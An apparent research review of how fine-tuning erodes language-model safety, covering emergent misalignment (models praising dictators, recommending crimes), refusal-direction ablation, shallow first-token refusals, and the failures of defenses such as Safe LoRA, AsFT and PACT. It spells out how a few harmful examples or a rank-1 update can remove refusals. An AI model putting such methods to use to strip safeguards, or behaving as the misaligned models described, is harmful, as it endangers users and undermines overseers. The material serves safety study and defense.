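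One hypothesis is that a steady push on the weights in one direction changes what the model writes, while random drift in the weights slowly degrades its internal representations and, with them, its understanding. If so, cutting the learning rate to a tenth should delay the change in writing by a factor of 10 and the loss of understanding by a factor of 100. Runs at three learning rates followed this pattern.

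A single distance can understate or overstate behavioral change. The models' writing changed when their weights had moved relatively little, and the weights kept moving long after the writing had settled. Measures of internal activity could also miss the early change, because the representations were still intact when the old behavior disappeared. If refusals work the same way, a model could stop refusing harmful requests while still representing them internally as harmful.

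Luo, Lee and colleagues found a similar separation in a model trained on English and French. After they fine-tuned it on English alone, it stopped writing French well before step 100, while its internal representations of French deteriorated only later. In two small Qwen coding models, they saw the separation only in some cases. They didn't test refusals.

Wang and colleagues saw a different order of events, in which the weights moved a long way before safety collapsed. One plausible reason is that the English text trained the model directly against writing French, whereas little in Dolly directly contradicts refusing harmful requests. Training on Dolly would then weaken refusals as a side effect, and those with wide margins would persist for a while.

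Luo, Lee and colleagues also added a penalty that pulled the weights back toward their original values. It slowed the later drift and could preserve the models' internal representations of the missing rules, but it did not prevent the early change in what the models wrote.

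## Fine-tuning experiments in which small updates changed behavior a lot

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the training data has nothing to do with them. The best-known evidence comes from Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They trained Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo for one pass over ordinary datasets, then gave each model 330 harmful instructions covering 11 kinds of prohibited use. GPT-4 scored every answer for harmfulness from 1 to 5, and the table gives the share that scored 5.

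| Model | Fine-tuning data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct (questions about images) | 0% | 18.8% |

In Chen and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning on Alpaca at the same learning rate moved Qwen2.5-7B's weights by about 2%. Deliberately harmful data did more damage with a smaller update. Five training steps on ten harmful examples raised Llama 2's rate of harmful responses from 0.3% to 50.0%. At Qi and colleagues' learning rate, five steps can move a weight by only about 0.00025, or roughly 1% of a typical weight of 0.02.

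In both models, fine-tuning on ordinary data most weakened refusals about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally increased the damage. Adding between 250 and 1,000 examples of safe refusals to Alpaca lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses from 31.8% to about 20–22%, still around four times the rate before fine-tuning.

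### Newer models and unreliable scores

*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports the same effect in newer models. After one pass of fine-tuning on the Dolly dataset, harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.30 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.20 for Qwen2.5-14B and 0.22 for Qwen2.5-32B, all substantially higher than before fine-tuning. The larger Qwen model was no safer than the smaller one, although Chen and colleagues expect fine-tuning to become safer as models grow.

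Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't always make a model less safe. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to train four models on tasks with checkable answers. For each model and task, they picked the version with the most correct answers, as a developer would. They then used Llama Guard 3 to classify that version's replies to 1,840 harmful questions. The table gives the share flagged as unsafe.

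| Fine-tuning data | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.4% | 5.1% | 27.0% | 6.8% |
| Grade-school mathematics | 11.2% | 6.9% | 8.5% | 7.0% |
| Science questions with reasoning | 10.8% | 3.6% | 14.2% | 5.7% |
| Multiple-choice science (ARC) | 10.7% | 6.5% | 48.7% | 35.8% |
| Yes/no questions (BoolQ) | 17.1% | 7.8% | 5.2% | 7.1% |

The rate rose in 11 of the 16 cases and fell in five, and eight of the rises were smaller than three percentage points. Training length may explain part of the difference from Qi and colleagues' results. In these experiments, harmfulness generally rose during the first two passes over the data and then fell, for reasons nobody has yet explained. Qi and colleagues trained their models for only one pass.

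The two largest rises are misleading. ARC answers are single letters, and the Qwen models trained on ARC often replied to harmful questions with a single letter too. Llama Guard flagged many of these replies as unsafe, although a single letter contains no harmful information. A search for refusal phrases would also miscount these replies as harmful, because they contain no refusal.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should interpret a fine-tuned model's safety score alongside its capability. They recommend choosing training settings by how well the model performs its new task, because arbitrary settings can produce arbitrary safety results. They also recommend always checking whether answers to the safety questions are coherent, and did this themselves by measuring how well another language model could predict the text.

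Safety measurements can conflict even when a model's answers are coherent. After training on mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than the original model on one set of harmful questions and less safe on another. During Llama-3.2-1B's training on Alpaca, the share of harmful answers fell while the share of harmful requests it complied with rose. A change of two or three points on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence of whether a model has become less safe. This criticism applies less to Qi and colleagues' results, because Alpaca and Dolly teach models to answer in full sentences and every rise was larger than 11 points.

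### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security holes, and the model began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answer to questions that had nothing to do with code. The effect largely disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected, compared with 6% on 48 questions they had registered in advance.

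Most studies of emergent misalignment use the same scoring rule. A judge model rates each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and an answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. The coherence requirement prevents the mistake with single-letter answers, but the misalignment rate still depends on whether researchers divide by all answers or only by the coherent ones. *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) repeated Betley and colleagues' experiment on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and found a rate of 4.8% among all answers and 6.6% among coherent ones.

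Refusal tests can miss this kind of misalignment. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) produced it in Qwen2.5-14B by training on risky financial advice. The model gave harmful answers to harmless questions. Its answers to a standard set of harmful requests stayed largely the same and showed no strong sign of a problem, so a developer who measured only the attack success rate could easily have approved the model.

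The effect is also far from universal. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o, then trained 12 open models on insecure code and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, with 671 and 235 billion weights, became significantly more misaligned than their copies in both runs. Three other models did so in one run. The effect grew with model size (correlation 0.67), whereas we would expect it to shrink if the wider basins of large models protected them.

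Training on bad advice often has a stronger effect than training on insecure code. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested models trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice with 168 questions outside those subjects, and 27% to 35% of the answers were misaligned. The paper also measured the likelihood of prewritten answers on a separate set of test pairs, and fine-tuning made the misaligned answer more likely relative to the aligned one in 27 of 30 comparisons. Fine-tuning therefore seems to make misaligned answers relatively more likely on most questions, even though most of the answers the models give are still aligned.

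### How one rank-1 adapter can be enough

Turner and colleagues showed in June 2025 that a single rank-1 LoRA adapter can cause emergent misalignment, and Rao and colleagues reproduced this result. A rank-1 update is the product of one column of numbers, b, and one row, a. For an input x, it changes the layer's output by

ΔWx = (a · x) × b

The dot product a · x measures how closely the input matches the pattern in a. The update multiplies b by this number and adds the result to the output. In Qwen2.5-14B, the vectors passed between layers have 5,120 numbers, so a rank-1 update to a square matrix of that width has only 10,240 trainable numbers.

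Low rank limits how many different changes an update can make to a layer's output, but not how large the change is or how many prompts it affects. If a · x is about 3 on almost every prompt, the update adds about 3b each time, and all later layers receive the altered signal. At this width, a rank-1 update can stretch some inputs about 36 times as much as random noise with the same L2 norm can stretch any input.

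In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) made an even simpler change. They trained a single vector and added it to a model's activations at one layer for every prompt, which also made the model generally misaligned.

### Higher rank, less misalignment

Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code with LoRA at four ranks and collected 800 answers from each model. They found that the lower-rank updates, which are more constrained, were less safe.

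| LoRA rank | Misaligned, all answers | Misaligned, coherent prose only | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 15.8% | 1.4% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 10.9% | 3.2% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 6.6% | 1.4% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 3.1% | 5.4% |

Higher-rank models answered more of the questions with code, which could have hidden their misalignment, but the misalignment rate also fell as rank increased among prose answers. The last column shows how often the models wrote insecure code, which they were trained to do. The rank 1 model had hardly learned to do this, yet a tenth of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned.

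Full fine-tuning on the same data changed the model's internal activity about 1.75 times as much as the rank-1 update did, but produced far less misalignment. Only 0.3% of the model's answers were misaligned, and four repeated runs gave similar results.

Drake and Eberstadt also tested whether full fine-tuning had avoided misalignment because its update was too large. They penalized distance from the original weights at three strengths. Misaligned answers stayed at or below about 1%, while the rate of insecure code, which the model was trained to write, fell from 9.9% to zero. The size of the update therefore doesn't explain the difference between the two methods. The test can't show whether such a penalty would protect a model that otherwise becomes misaligned.

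These results don't make high rank a general safeguard, and a developer can't compare the safety of updates by rank alone. In the 7- and 14-billion-weight versions of the model, misalignment stayed at or below about 2% at every rank. Full fine-tuning of the 32-billion-weight model on bad medical advice produced about 22% misaligned answers.

### Why a general shift may be easier to learn

Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a low-rank update has too little room to learn insecure coding as a separate skill, so training instead strengthens the model's existing general tendency toward misbehavior, which also makes insecure code more likely. A higher-rank update would have room for the narrow skill.

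Soligo, Turner and colleagues trained a model on bad medical advice, and it then gave misaligned answers to general questions about 40% of the time. To confine the bad advice to medicine, they had to add a KL penalty for changing the model's answers on other subjects. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and gave no misaligned answers to the general questions.

They then scaled each update up and down and measured the loss on the medical data. The general solution reached a lower loss, typically with a smaller weight change. Yet it altered the model's outputs more, with about twice the KL divergence from the original model, even on medical questions.

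To compare stability, they mixed noise into each trained matrix or vector x:

x′ = √(1 − ε²) x + εy

Here y is random noise perpendicular to x, and ε sets its share. If y is as long as x, mixing it in changes only the direction of x. The loss rose faster for the narrow solution than for the general one as ε increased. When the researchers removed the KL penalty and continued training, the narrow solution turned back into the general one.

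In a discussion below the post, one of the researchers proposed that the losses differ because a narrow solution has to recognize medical questions, and rare failures to do so add a lot to the training loss. Suppose a generally misaligned model assigns a probability of 0.5 to each next token in the training answers, for a loss of 0.69. A narrow model assigns 0.6 in 95% of cases but only 0.001 in the 5% where it fails to recognize the subject. Its average probability is higher, at 0.57, but its loss is also higher, at 0.83.

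One commenter doubted this account because language models should easily recognize a medical question. Another found the result unsurprising because GPT-4o had written the bad advice from a short instruction to be subtly misaligned, and learning the equivalent of that instruction may be easier than learning it with a condition attached. The comparison is also weak because the narrow model was trained with an extra penalty, so we would expect it to fit the medical data less well and to move away once the penalty was removed.

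Some evidence suggests that fine-tuning on different harmful datasets changes models in similar ways. *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behavior* reports that the weight updates point in similar directions, and that mixtures of the resulting models stay harmful. But in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that similarity in the models' internal activity depended on the datasets. The directions associated with misalignment had an average cosine similarity of 0.77 between models trained on medical and financial advice, but −0.04 between models trained on medical advice and insecure code.

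Soligo, Turner and colleagues also noticed that a model can learn the general solution and still show no misalignment when tested. With a weaker KL penalty, some models gave no misaligned answers at first but became misaligned when the researchers scaled up the same update. Before the scaling, the models' margins had presumably shifted without crossing zero.

### Does misalignment appear suddenly?

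*Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026) describes two 2025 studies suggesting that misalignment begins at a recognizable point in training, which developers could watch for. One found that rank-1 adapters learned the direction responsible for misalignment within a narrow window of training steps. In the other, Arnold and Lörch found that the gradient norm peaked well before behavior changed, so the peak might serve as an early warning.

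Rao and colleagues looked for this transition and found no reliable sign of it. At each point in training, they compared the direction back to the adapter's weights five steps earlier with the direction forward to its weights five steps later. A cosine of −1 means the weights are moving in a straight line, and +1 means they have doubled back. The cosine spiked around step 200 of the first training round, but the spike didn't coincide with a rise in misalignment, and no similar spike appeared in later rounds. The comparison between the spike and misalignment may be flawed, because the spike appears to come from the rank-1 run and the misalignment scores from a run with larger adapters.

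They also found that an incidental difference in the training data can make a model appear to have changed. When they retrained a misaligned model on safe financial advice, it recovered within 40 examples, and further harmful training then seemed unable to misalign it. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and once the researchers matched the lengths, the retrained model could become misaligned again.

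Schreiber and Goldstein report that misalignment appeared late in learning the task, and sometimes abruptly. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1's alignment stayed close to that of its secure-code copy until step 8 of 40, when it had learned 93% of the coding task, and then fell quickly. Across all the affected runs, the last safe checkpoint had learned 93% of the task on average. A checkpoint counted as safe if its difference from the secure-code copy wasn't statistically significant, but a test with 720 answers can miss a small difference. Stopping early usually also means a smaller update, so update size may be more useful for choosing when to stop a run than for comparing different runs.

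Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found a more gradual pattern, in which misalignment usually grew as the training loss fell. Both findings could be right, because the loss often keeps falling after a model has mastered a task by a pass/fail measure. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues also tried several learning-rate schedules for one model and dataset, and none gave much better alignment at the same or a lower loss.

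Scoring can make a gradual change look sudden. Nadaf's judge model used only about ten different alignment scores, so the share of answers scored below 30 mostly reflected how often it gave one particular score. Judges also disagree. When Li and colleagues rated 200 answers by hand, the rank correlation with their judge's scores was 0.60. By contrast, Drake and Eberstadt's two judge models agreed 97.8% of the time on whether an answer was misaligned, though such agreement is easier to reach when few answers are misaligned.

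### What the first training step reveals

Nadaf tested whether a measurement on the weights could have given a warning before training. For 75 groups of questions unrelated to the training data, Nadaf calculated the gradient of the margin between a misaligned and an aligned answer, then measured how closely the first fine-tuning step pointed in the gradient's direction.

| First training step on Qwen2.5-14B | Cosine with the misalignment gradient |
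|---|---|
| Random direction | 0.000003 |
| Insecure code | 0.0192 |
| Ordinary chat | 0.0233 |
| Insecure code, no longer matched to its prompts | 0.0316 |

A step on any real text moved the model toward misaligned answers far more than a random step did, but ordinary chat moved it further than insecure code. A developer who screened datasets by this measure would have rejected the chat data before the insecure code. The finished updates of three models known to be misaligned scored only a fifth to a seventh as high as the first step on insecure code.

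The measurement was more sensitive when the two datasets contained identical code and differed only in its stated purpose. The first training step on code presented without explanation pushed the margin about 7% further toward misalignment than the first step on the same code presented as teaching material. Across questions, the first-step measurement correlated at 0.77 to 0.80 with how far the margin later moved, but it mostly predicted which questions' margins moved easily with either dataset. After training, the judge rated 1.8% to 5.2% of answers from the insecure-code models as misaligned, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% from the educational models. Betley and colleagues had found more misalignment in the insecure-code models.

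Li and colleagues got a better forecast by measuring, before fine-tuning, how far each test question lay from the average training prompt in the model's internal representation. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, questions closer to the training data later drew more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. This correlation is between averages over groups of up to 20 questions, at the best layer for each model, so predictions for single questions would be less accurate. Changing only the format of the data, by rewriting advice as code or code as advice, cut misalignment by an average of 52.5%.

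A developer could use Li and colleagues' distance to choose which questions to test, since it shows where the effects of a harmful dataset are likely to spread. It can't justify skipping the tests, because it doesn't measure whether a dataset is harmful.

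## Where refusal sits in the weights, and whether protecting it works

Researchers can find out what refusals depend on by changing only one part of a model and checking whether the model still refuses. This tests causation more directly than looking for correlations does. A developer who knew which part mattered could try to protect it during fine-tuning.

### A few weights and a few directions

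Refusals might be fragile because they depend on a small share of the weights. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, tested this on chat versions of Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion weights. They found that about 3% of the weights mattered for refusing harmful requests but not for following ordinary instructions. Disabling those weights raised the attack success rate from 0 to over 90%, while average accuracy on six standard tests changed little. They also searched for critical ranks instead of single weights and found that about 2.5% of the ranks had a similar role.

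In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied chat models' internal activity instead of their weights. In each model, they found one direction of activity that controlled refusals. Removing activity along this direction made the models answer many harmful requests they had previously refused, and adding activity along it made them refuse harmless ones.

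The refusal direction is in the model's activation space, which has a few thousand dimensions, not in its weight space. But it helps explain how a small weight update can have a large effect, because even a rank-1 adapter can shift activations along one direction on almost every prompt.

Later work found more than one such direction. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in many languages, summarizes two results from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusals. Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for harmfulness from a direction for refusal, and showed that a model can still represent a request as harmful after an attack suppresses the refusal.

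*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal, such as refusing on safety grounds or because a request is unclear. The directions differed, but strengthening any of them had much the same effect on how often the model refused harmful and harmless requests. Removing one left other components of refusal in place. A developer who protects a single direction could therefore miss damage to the others.

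### The first few tokens

Refusals may also depend on the first few tokens of the answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When they made base models, which had no safety training, begin every answer with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama-2-7B and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma-7B.

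Safety training can make a model look safe by changing only the first few tokens of its answers, and this seems to be mostly what it does. On harmful answers, the KL divergence between the chat and base models was much larger at the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer had begun, the chat models continued it more than half the time.

Qi, Panda and colleagues trace this to how developers train refusals. People rarely write training examples in which an answer starts out harmful and then turns into a refusal. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal is almost never penalized for what it would have written after a different opening.

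If safety depends on the first few tokens of a response, very little training should remove it. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The training loss, its gradient and the change in the model's output probabilities were all largest at the first few tokens.

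In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested which tokens matter for refusal, wherever they occur in the answer. They picked the 50 tokens, such as "I" and "cannot", whose probabilities on harmful requests rose most from Qwen2.5's base model to its chat model. Raising the logits of these tokens by 5 cut the attack success rate from 33.5% to 0.5%, while doing the same for 50 random tokens gave a rate of 35.0%. Blocking the 50 tokens entirely raised the rate only to 41.5%, so the model could often avoid a harmful answer without them. The starting rate of 33.5% suggests they tested the base model, since the chat model's rate on the same benchmark was 3%. If so, the test is weaker evidence about refusals that come from safety training.

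*ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still describes current safety training as shallow. It trains a model to assess each request before deciding how to answer, which spreads the difference between the trained and untrained models over the whole assessment instead of the first few tokens.

### From recognizing harm to refusing

Guo and colleagues argue that ordinary fine-tuning leaves a model's ability to recognize harm intact but breaks the link from recognition to refusal in the last layers. They support this by measuring curvature, each layer's internal state, and the effect of copying that state from one model to another.

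After fine-tuning, curvature rose mostly at the end of the network. Training on 100 Alpaca examples raised the largest eigenvalue for safety prompts 11.2-fold in the last layer's feed-forward output matrix, while it kept falling in the middle layers. For a model trained on science questions, the same fine-tuning raised the corresponding eigenvalue only 1.2-fold. Curvature also rises when a refusal becomes less certain, so the increase could be a result of the damage rather than its cause. That wouldn't explain why it rose only in the last layers.

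The researchers then used the logit lens, which treats a layer's internal state as if it came from the last layer and converts it into a score for every possible next token. At the start of each answer, they subtracted the highest compliance-token score from the highest refusal-token score. In the aligned model, this margin became positive in the late layers. After fine-tuning, the refusal score still rose from layer to layer, but the compliance score rose earlier and ended higher, so the average margin never became positive.

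To test for a cause, they ran the aligned and fine-tuned models on the same harmful request. They copied one model's internal state at a given layer into the other and let the remaining layers finish. The effect is

(margin after copying − recipient's margin) / (donor's margin − recipient's margin)

Guo and colleagues copied the aligned model's final-layer state into the fine-tuned model and measured an effect of 96.9%, meaning that copying closed 96.9% of the gap between the two models' margins. For example, if the fine-tuned model had a margin of −2 and the aligned model had 6, copying would raise the fine-tuned model's margin to 5.75, closing 7.75 of the 8 points between them. Copying in the other direction made the aligned model's margin negative.

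Only a normalization and one matrix remain between the last layer and the logits, so copying that layer's state transfers almost everything the donor computed. This result is therefore weak evidence of where the models began to differ. The effect of copying the state at earlier layers is more informative. It grew with depth and became dominant only at the final layer, which supports a late change, although small changes in many layers could produce a similar pattern.

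Bach and colleagues found weak evidence of the same thing in their study of gradient-based sample selection. They compared the gradients of training examples with the direction from the aligned model back to the pretrained one, using only the weights that alignment had changed most. In the last layer, large gradients pointed slightly more in that direction than moderate ones did. The middle layers showed no such difference.

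If fine-tuning only breaks a link, repairing it should be easy. Guo and colleagues found that 10 safety examples brought the attack success rate back to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 ordinary examples, and that 50 safety examples were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. Without retraining, starting each answer with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" cut the rate from 85.7% to 34.9% in one version of Llama-3.1-8B and from 59.6% to 2.1% in another.

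The researchers conclude that the model's internal representation of harm survived. But Qi, Panda and colleagues' base models, which had no safety training, also refused after an apologetic opening, so this test can't show that anything from safety training survived. The result does fit Guo and colleagues' broader view that models learn to represent harm in pretraining and that safety training only connects this representation to refusing. The 0% rates are also ambiguous, since a model that refuses everything would also score 0%, and the general-knowledge and reading tests used to check usefulness don't measure unnecessary refusals.

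As well as weakening refusals, full fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 68.6% to 55.0%. After 5,000 examples the score was 28.0%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. LoRA did much less damage at first. After 100 examples, the attack success rate was 2.4% with LoRA, compared with 75.4% with full fine-tuning, but LoRA's rate reached 44.8% after 5,000.

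### Freezing weights and restricting directions

Wei and colleagues found that freezing the 3% of weights on which refusals seem to depend protected refusals only against minor changes to the model. Inexpensive fine-tuning attacks still worked, and Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways around the original safety mechanism. Guo and colleagues' measurements show how this could happen. Training that raises the compliance score can end refusals without lowering the refusal score.

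Other defenses restrict the direction of the update. Safe LoRA (Hsu et al., 2024) subtracts the base model's weights from the chat model's to get an alignment direction. The developer fine-tunes with LoRA as usual, then compares the update with this direction. If the two differ too much, Safe LoRA keeps only the part of the update that lies along the alignment direction.

Suppose alignment changed two weights by (0.3, 0.4), and fine-tuning then changes them by (0.10, 0.05). The part of the fine-tuning update along the alignment direction is (0.06, 0.08), and the remainder is (0.04, −0.03), with length 0.05. If Safe LoRA projects the update, it keeps the first part and discards the remainder.

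Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, apply the restriction during training instead of afterwards. Their method minimizes

task loss + λ × (length of the part of the update off the alignment direction)²

With λ = 1, the update in the example adds 0.05², or 0.0025, to the loss. Training can still move the weights off the alignment direction, but only if the task loss falls by more than the penalty rises.

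Both methods miss updates that move backward along the alignment direction, because a projection doesn't distinguish backward from forward. In the example, the update (−0.3, −0.4) lies exactly along that direction but would turn the chat model back into the base model. AsFT wouldn't penalize it and Safe LoRA wouldn't change it. Both methods rely on fine-tuning not moving the weights backward.

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat with LoRA on 1,000 examples, 10% of them harmful. On news classification, 17.6% of answers to harmful requests were unsafe after plain fine-tuning, 5.6% with Safe LoRA and 4.0% with AsFT. Task accuracy was 84.3%, 81.2% and 84.3%, respectively. On mathematics, the unsafe shares were 56.0%, 36.0% and 14.4%, in the same order. When the news data contained no harmful examples, there was little damage to prevent, with unsafe shares of 2.4% after plain fine-tuning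 and 1.6% with AsFT.

### Is the basin narrow?

Yang and colleagues justify the penalty by arguing that the safety basin is wide along the alignment direction and narrow across it. They measured how far they could move three models along each direction before safety failed. They defined the harmful direction as the weight change from fine-tuning on harmful data.

| Model | Alignment direction | Harmful direction | Ratio |
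|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.1287 | 0.0099 | 13 |
| Qwen-2 | 0.6594 | 0.0149 | 44 |
| Gemma-2 | 0.3069 | 0.0046 | 67 |

This is good evidence that the basin is narrow in a direction that harmful training takes, but not that it is narrow in every direction perpendicular to alignment. Random directions are also almost perpendicular to alignment, and models tolerated fairly large random changes in Peng and colleagues' scans.

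The researchers also report that the harmful direction is closer to perpendicular than random directions are, with an average cosine of 0.0006 compared with 0.0085. In a space of seven billion dimensions, a random direction would typically have a cosine of about 0.00001, so 0.0085 is surprisingly high. Both reported cosines are so close to zero that being perpendicular can't distinguish harmful updates from harmless ones.

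If the alignment difference counts as one direction among billions, AsFT penalizes nearly every possible update, and some of its benefit may come from keeping the update small. Yang and colleagues also tried penalizing only movement along the alignment direction. Harmful answers remained common, but that penalty restricts almost nothing. A better control would penalize the length of the whole update. If the difference instead enters the formula as a square matrix of full rank, the projection leaves every update unchanged and the penalty is zero.

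### Retests on other models

Wang, Shi and colleagues compared Safe LoRA and AsFT with two defenses that constrain outputs instead of weights. One is Qi, Panda and colleagues' method, which limits changes in the probabilities of the first few tokens. The other is their own method, PACT, which penalizes changes in the relative probabilities of the 50 safety tokens. They used 5,000 training examples, 10% of them harmful, and measured the attack success rate on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests.

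| Model and task | Before | Plain fine-tuning | First-token limit | Safe LoRA | AsFT | PACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 7.0% | 94.5% | 80.0% | 44.5% | 48.0% | 29.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, film reviews | 7.0% | 95.0% | 45.5% | 95.0% | 93.5% | 20.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, news | 7.0% | 95.0% | 45.5% | 95.0% | 70.5% | 13.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 9.5% | 87.0% | 78.5% | 9.0% | 95.0% | 0.0% |
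| Llama-3.2-1B, mathematics | 16.0% | 77.0% | 34.5% | 13.0% | 7.0% | 4.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B, mathematics | 0.0% | 86.0% | 42.5% | 57.0% | 87.0% | 14.5% |

Safe LoRA and AsFT each worked well in some cases and failed completely in others. In a retest on Llama-3.1-8B, AsFT did worse than plain fine-tuning, although Yang and colleagues had found that it cut unsafe answers from 73.6% to 15.2% on the similar Llama-3-8B. The retest used five times as much data for a different task, and it came from a paper promoting a competing method. But the results show that a developer can't assume either defense will work on a new model or dataset.

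PACT did best in every row, but this only modestly supports the idea that safety depends on a few tokens. On the news task, a KL penalty on all tokens gave an attack success rate of 73.0%. Restricting the penalty to the 50 safety tokens lowered the rate only to 69.0%, and giving the more important tokens more weight lowered it to 51.5%. The largest improvement, to 10.5%, came from adding the aligned model's predictions computed without the user's request, so that a harmful request couldn't distort them. When the news data contained no harmful examples, plain fine-tuning raised the rate only from 7.0% to 8.0%, so the comparison mostly concerns contaminated data.

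Choosing safer training data is no more dependable. Guo and colleagues used a second method to select 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients conflict little with safety. In one of three versions of Llama-3.1-8B, these examples did more damage than random ones, with an attack success rate of 70.6% compared with 63.4%.

### Does safety have directions of its own?

Directional defenses assume that some directions in weight space affect safety much more than usefulness. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on five Llama and Qwen models in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*. They took the main directions of two weight updates, one from alignment and one from training a base model only on safe answers. They then compared each set of directions with updates from fine-tuning on mathematics and on harmful examples.

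The harmful updates did not lie more in the main directions than the mathematics updates did. For both improvements in mathematics and increases in harmfulness, keeping only the part of an update in the main directions preserved more of its effect than keeping an equally large part in random directions. Any training therefore seems to have a strong effect in the main directions.

The researchers next trained on mathematics data containing 20% harmful examples and tried to filter the harm out of the update. In Qwen-2.5-3B, the unfiltered update raised mathematics accuracy from 61% to 73% and harmfulness from 1.47 to 1.99 on a scale from 1 to 5. Filtering with half of the alignment directions reduced accuracy to 65% and harmfulness to 1.69, which removed about two-thirds of the accuracy gain and 58% of the increase in harmfulness. The tradeoff was no worse with a filter based on random directions,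 which gave 64% accuracy and a harmfulness score of 1.57.

They also measured how much the main directions of different updates overlap, from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (identical). If safety had its own subspace, alignment and harmful training should both move the weights within it, in opposite directions. But the harmful update overlapped more with the mathematics update than with the alignment update. In models trained only on safe answers, the largest overlap was between the mathematics and safety updates. The results were similar for single layers and for a different method of safety training. They also found no separate region of internal activity for harmful prompts.

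These results weaken the case for filtering updates by alignment direction, but they don't rule out a small subspace that matters for safety. The directions that carry most of an update dominate the overlap measure. If two updates each had 100 main directions and shared 99 of them, the overlap would be at least 0.99, even if the remaining direction controlled refusals. This could explain why Arditi and colleagues found a direction of activity that controls refusals while Ponkshe and colleagues found no separate region for harmful prompts.

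Wei and colleagues' experiment is also hard to reconcile with a complete overlap between safety and usefulness, because disabling the 3% of weights they selected removed refusals but left most other abilities intact. They had excluded weights that matter for ordinary tasks, whereas Ponkshe and colleagues used all the main directions of an update. AsFT's results on the news task also appear to contradict a complete overlap, because unsafe answers fell by more than three-quarters with no loss of accuracy. A defense can evidently improve safety on a particular task without a proportional loss of usefulness, but the retests show that such gains are unreliable. Guo and colleagues cite Ponkshe and colleagues' study as evidence that safety occupies a low-dimensional subspace, but the study found the opposite.

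### Restoring refusals after fine-tuning

Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, repair the model after fine-tuning. They change the weights to make harmful text less likely, while trying to keep the loss on the new task from rising by more than 0.1. The step is

Δθ = H⁻¹g

where g is the gradient of the loss on harmful examples and H is the curvature of the task loss. Multiplying by H⁻¹ makes the step short where the task loss is sharply curved and long where it is flat.

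Suppose the gradient g of the loss on harmful text is (1, 1), and the task loss has a curvature of 100 in one weight and 1 in the other. The method moves the weights by (0.01, 1), which raises the loss on harmful text by about 1.01 and the task loss by about 0.5. A plain gradient step with the same effect on harmful text would move both weights by 0.505 and raise the task loss by about 12.9.

The researchers argue that this works because fine-tuning preserves the geometry of safety. As evidence, they compared the losses on individual examples before and after fine-tuning Llama-2-7B. The correlation was 0.992 for harmful content but only 0.056 for examples from Dolly, the dataset used for fine-tuning. But if fine-tuning lowered the loss on every harmful answer by the same amount, making them all more likely, the correlation would be exactly 1, even if the model had stopped refusing.

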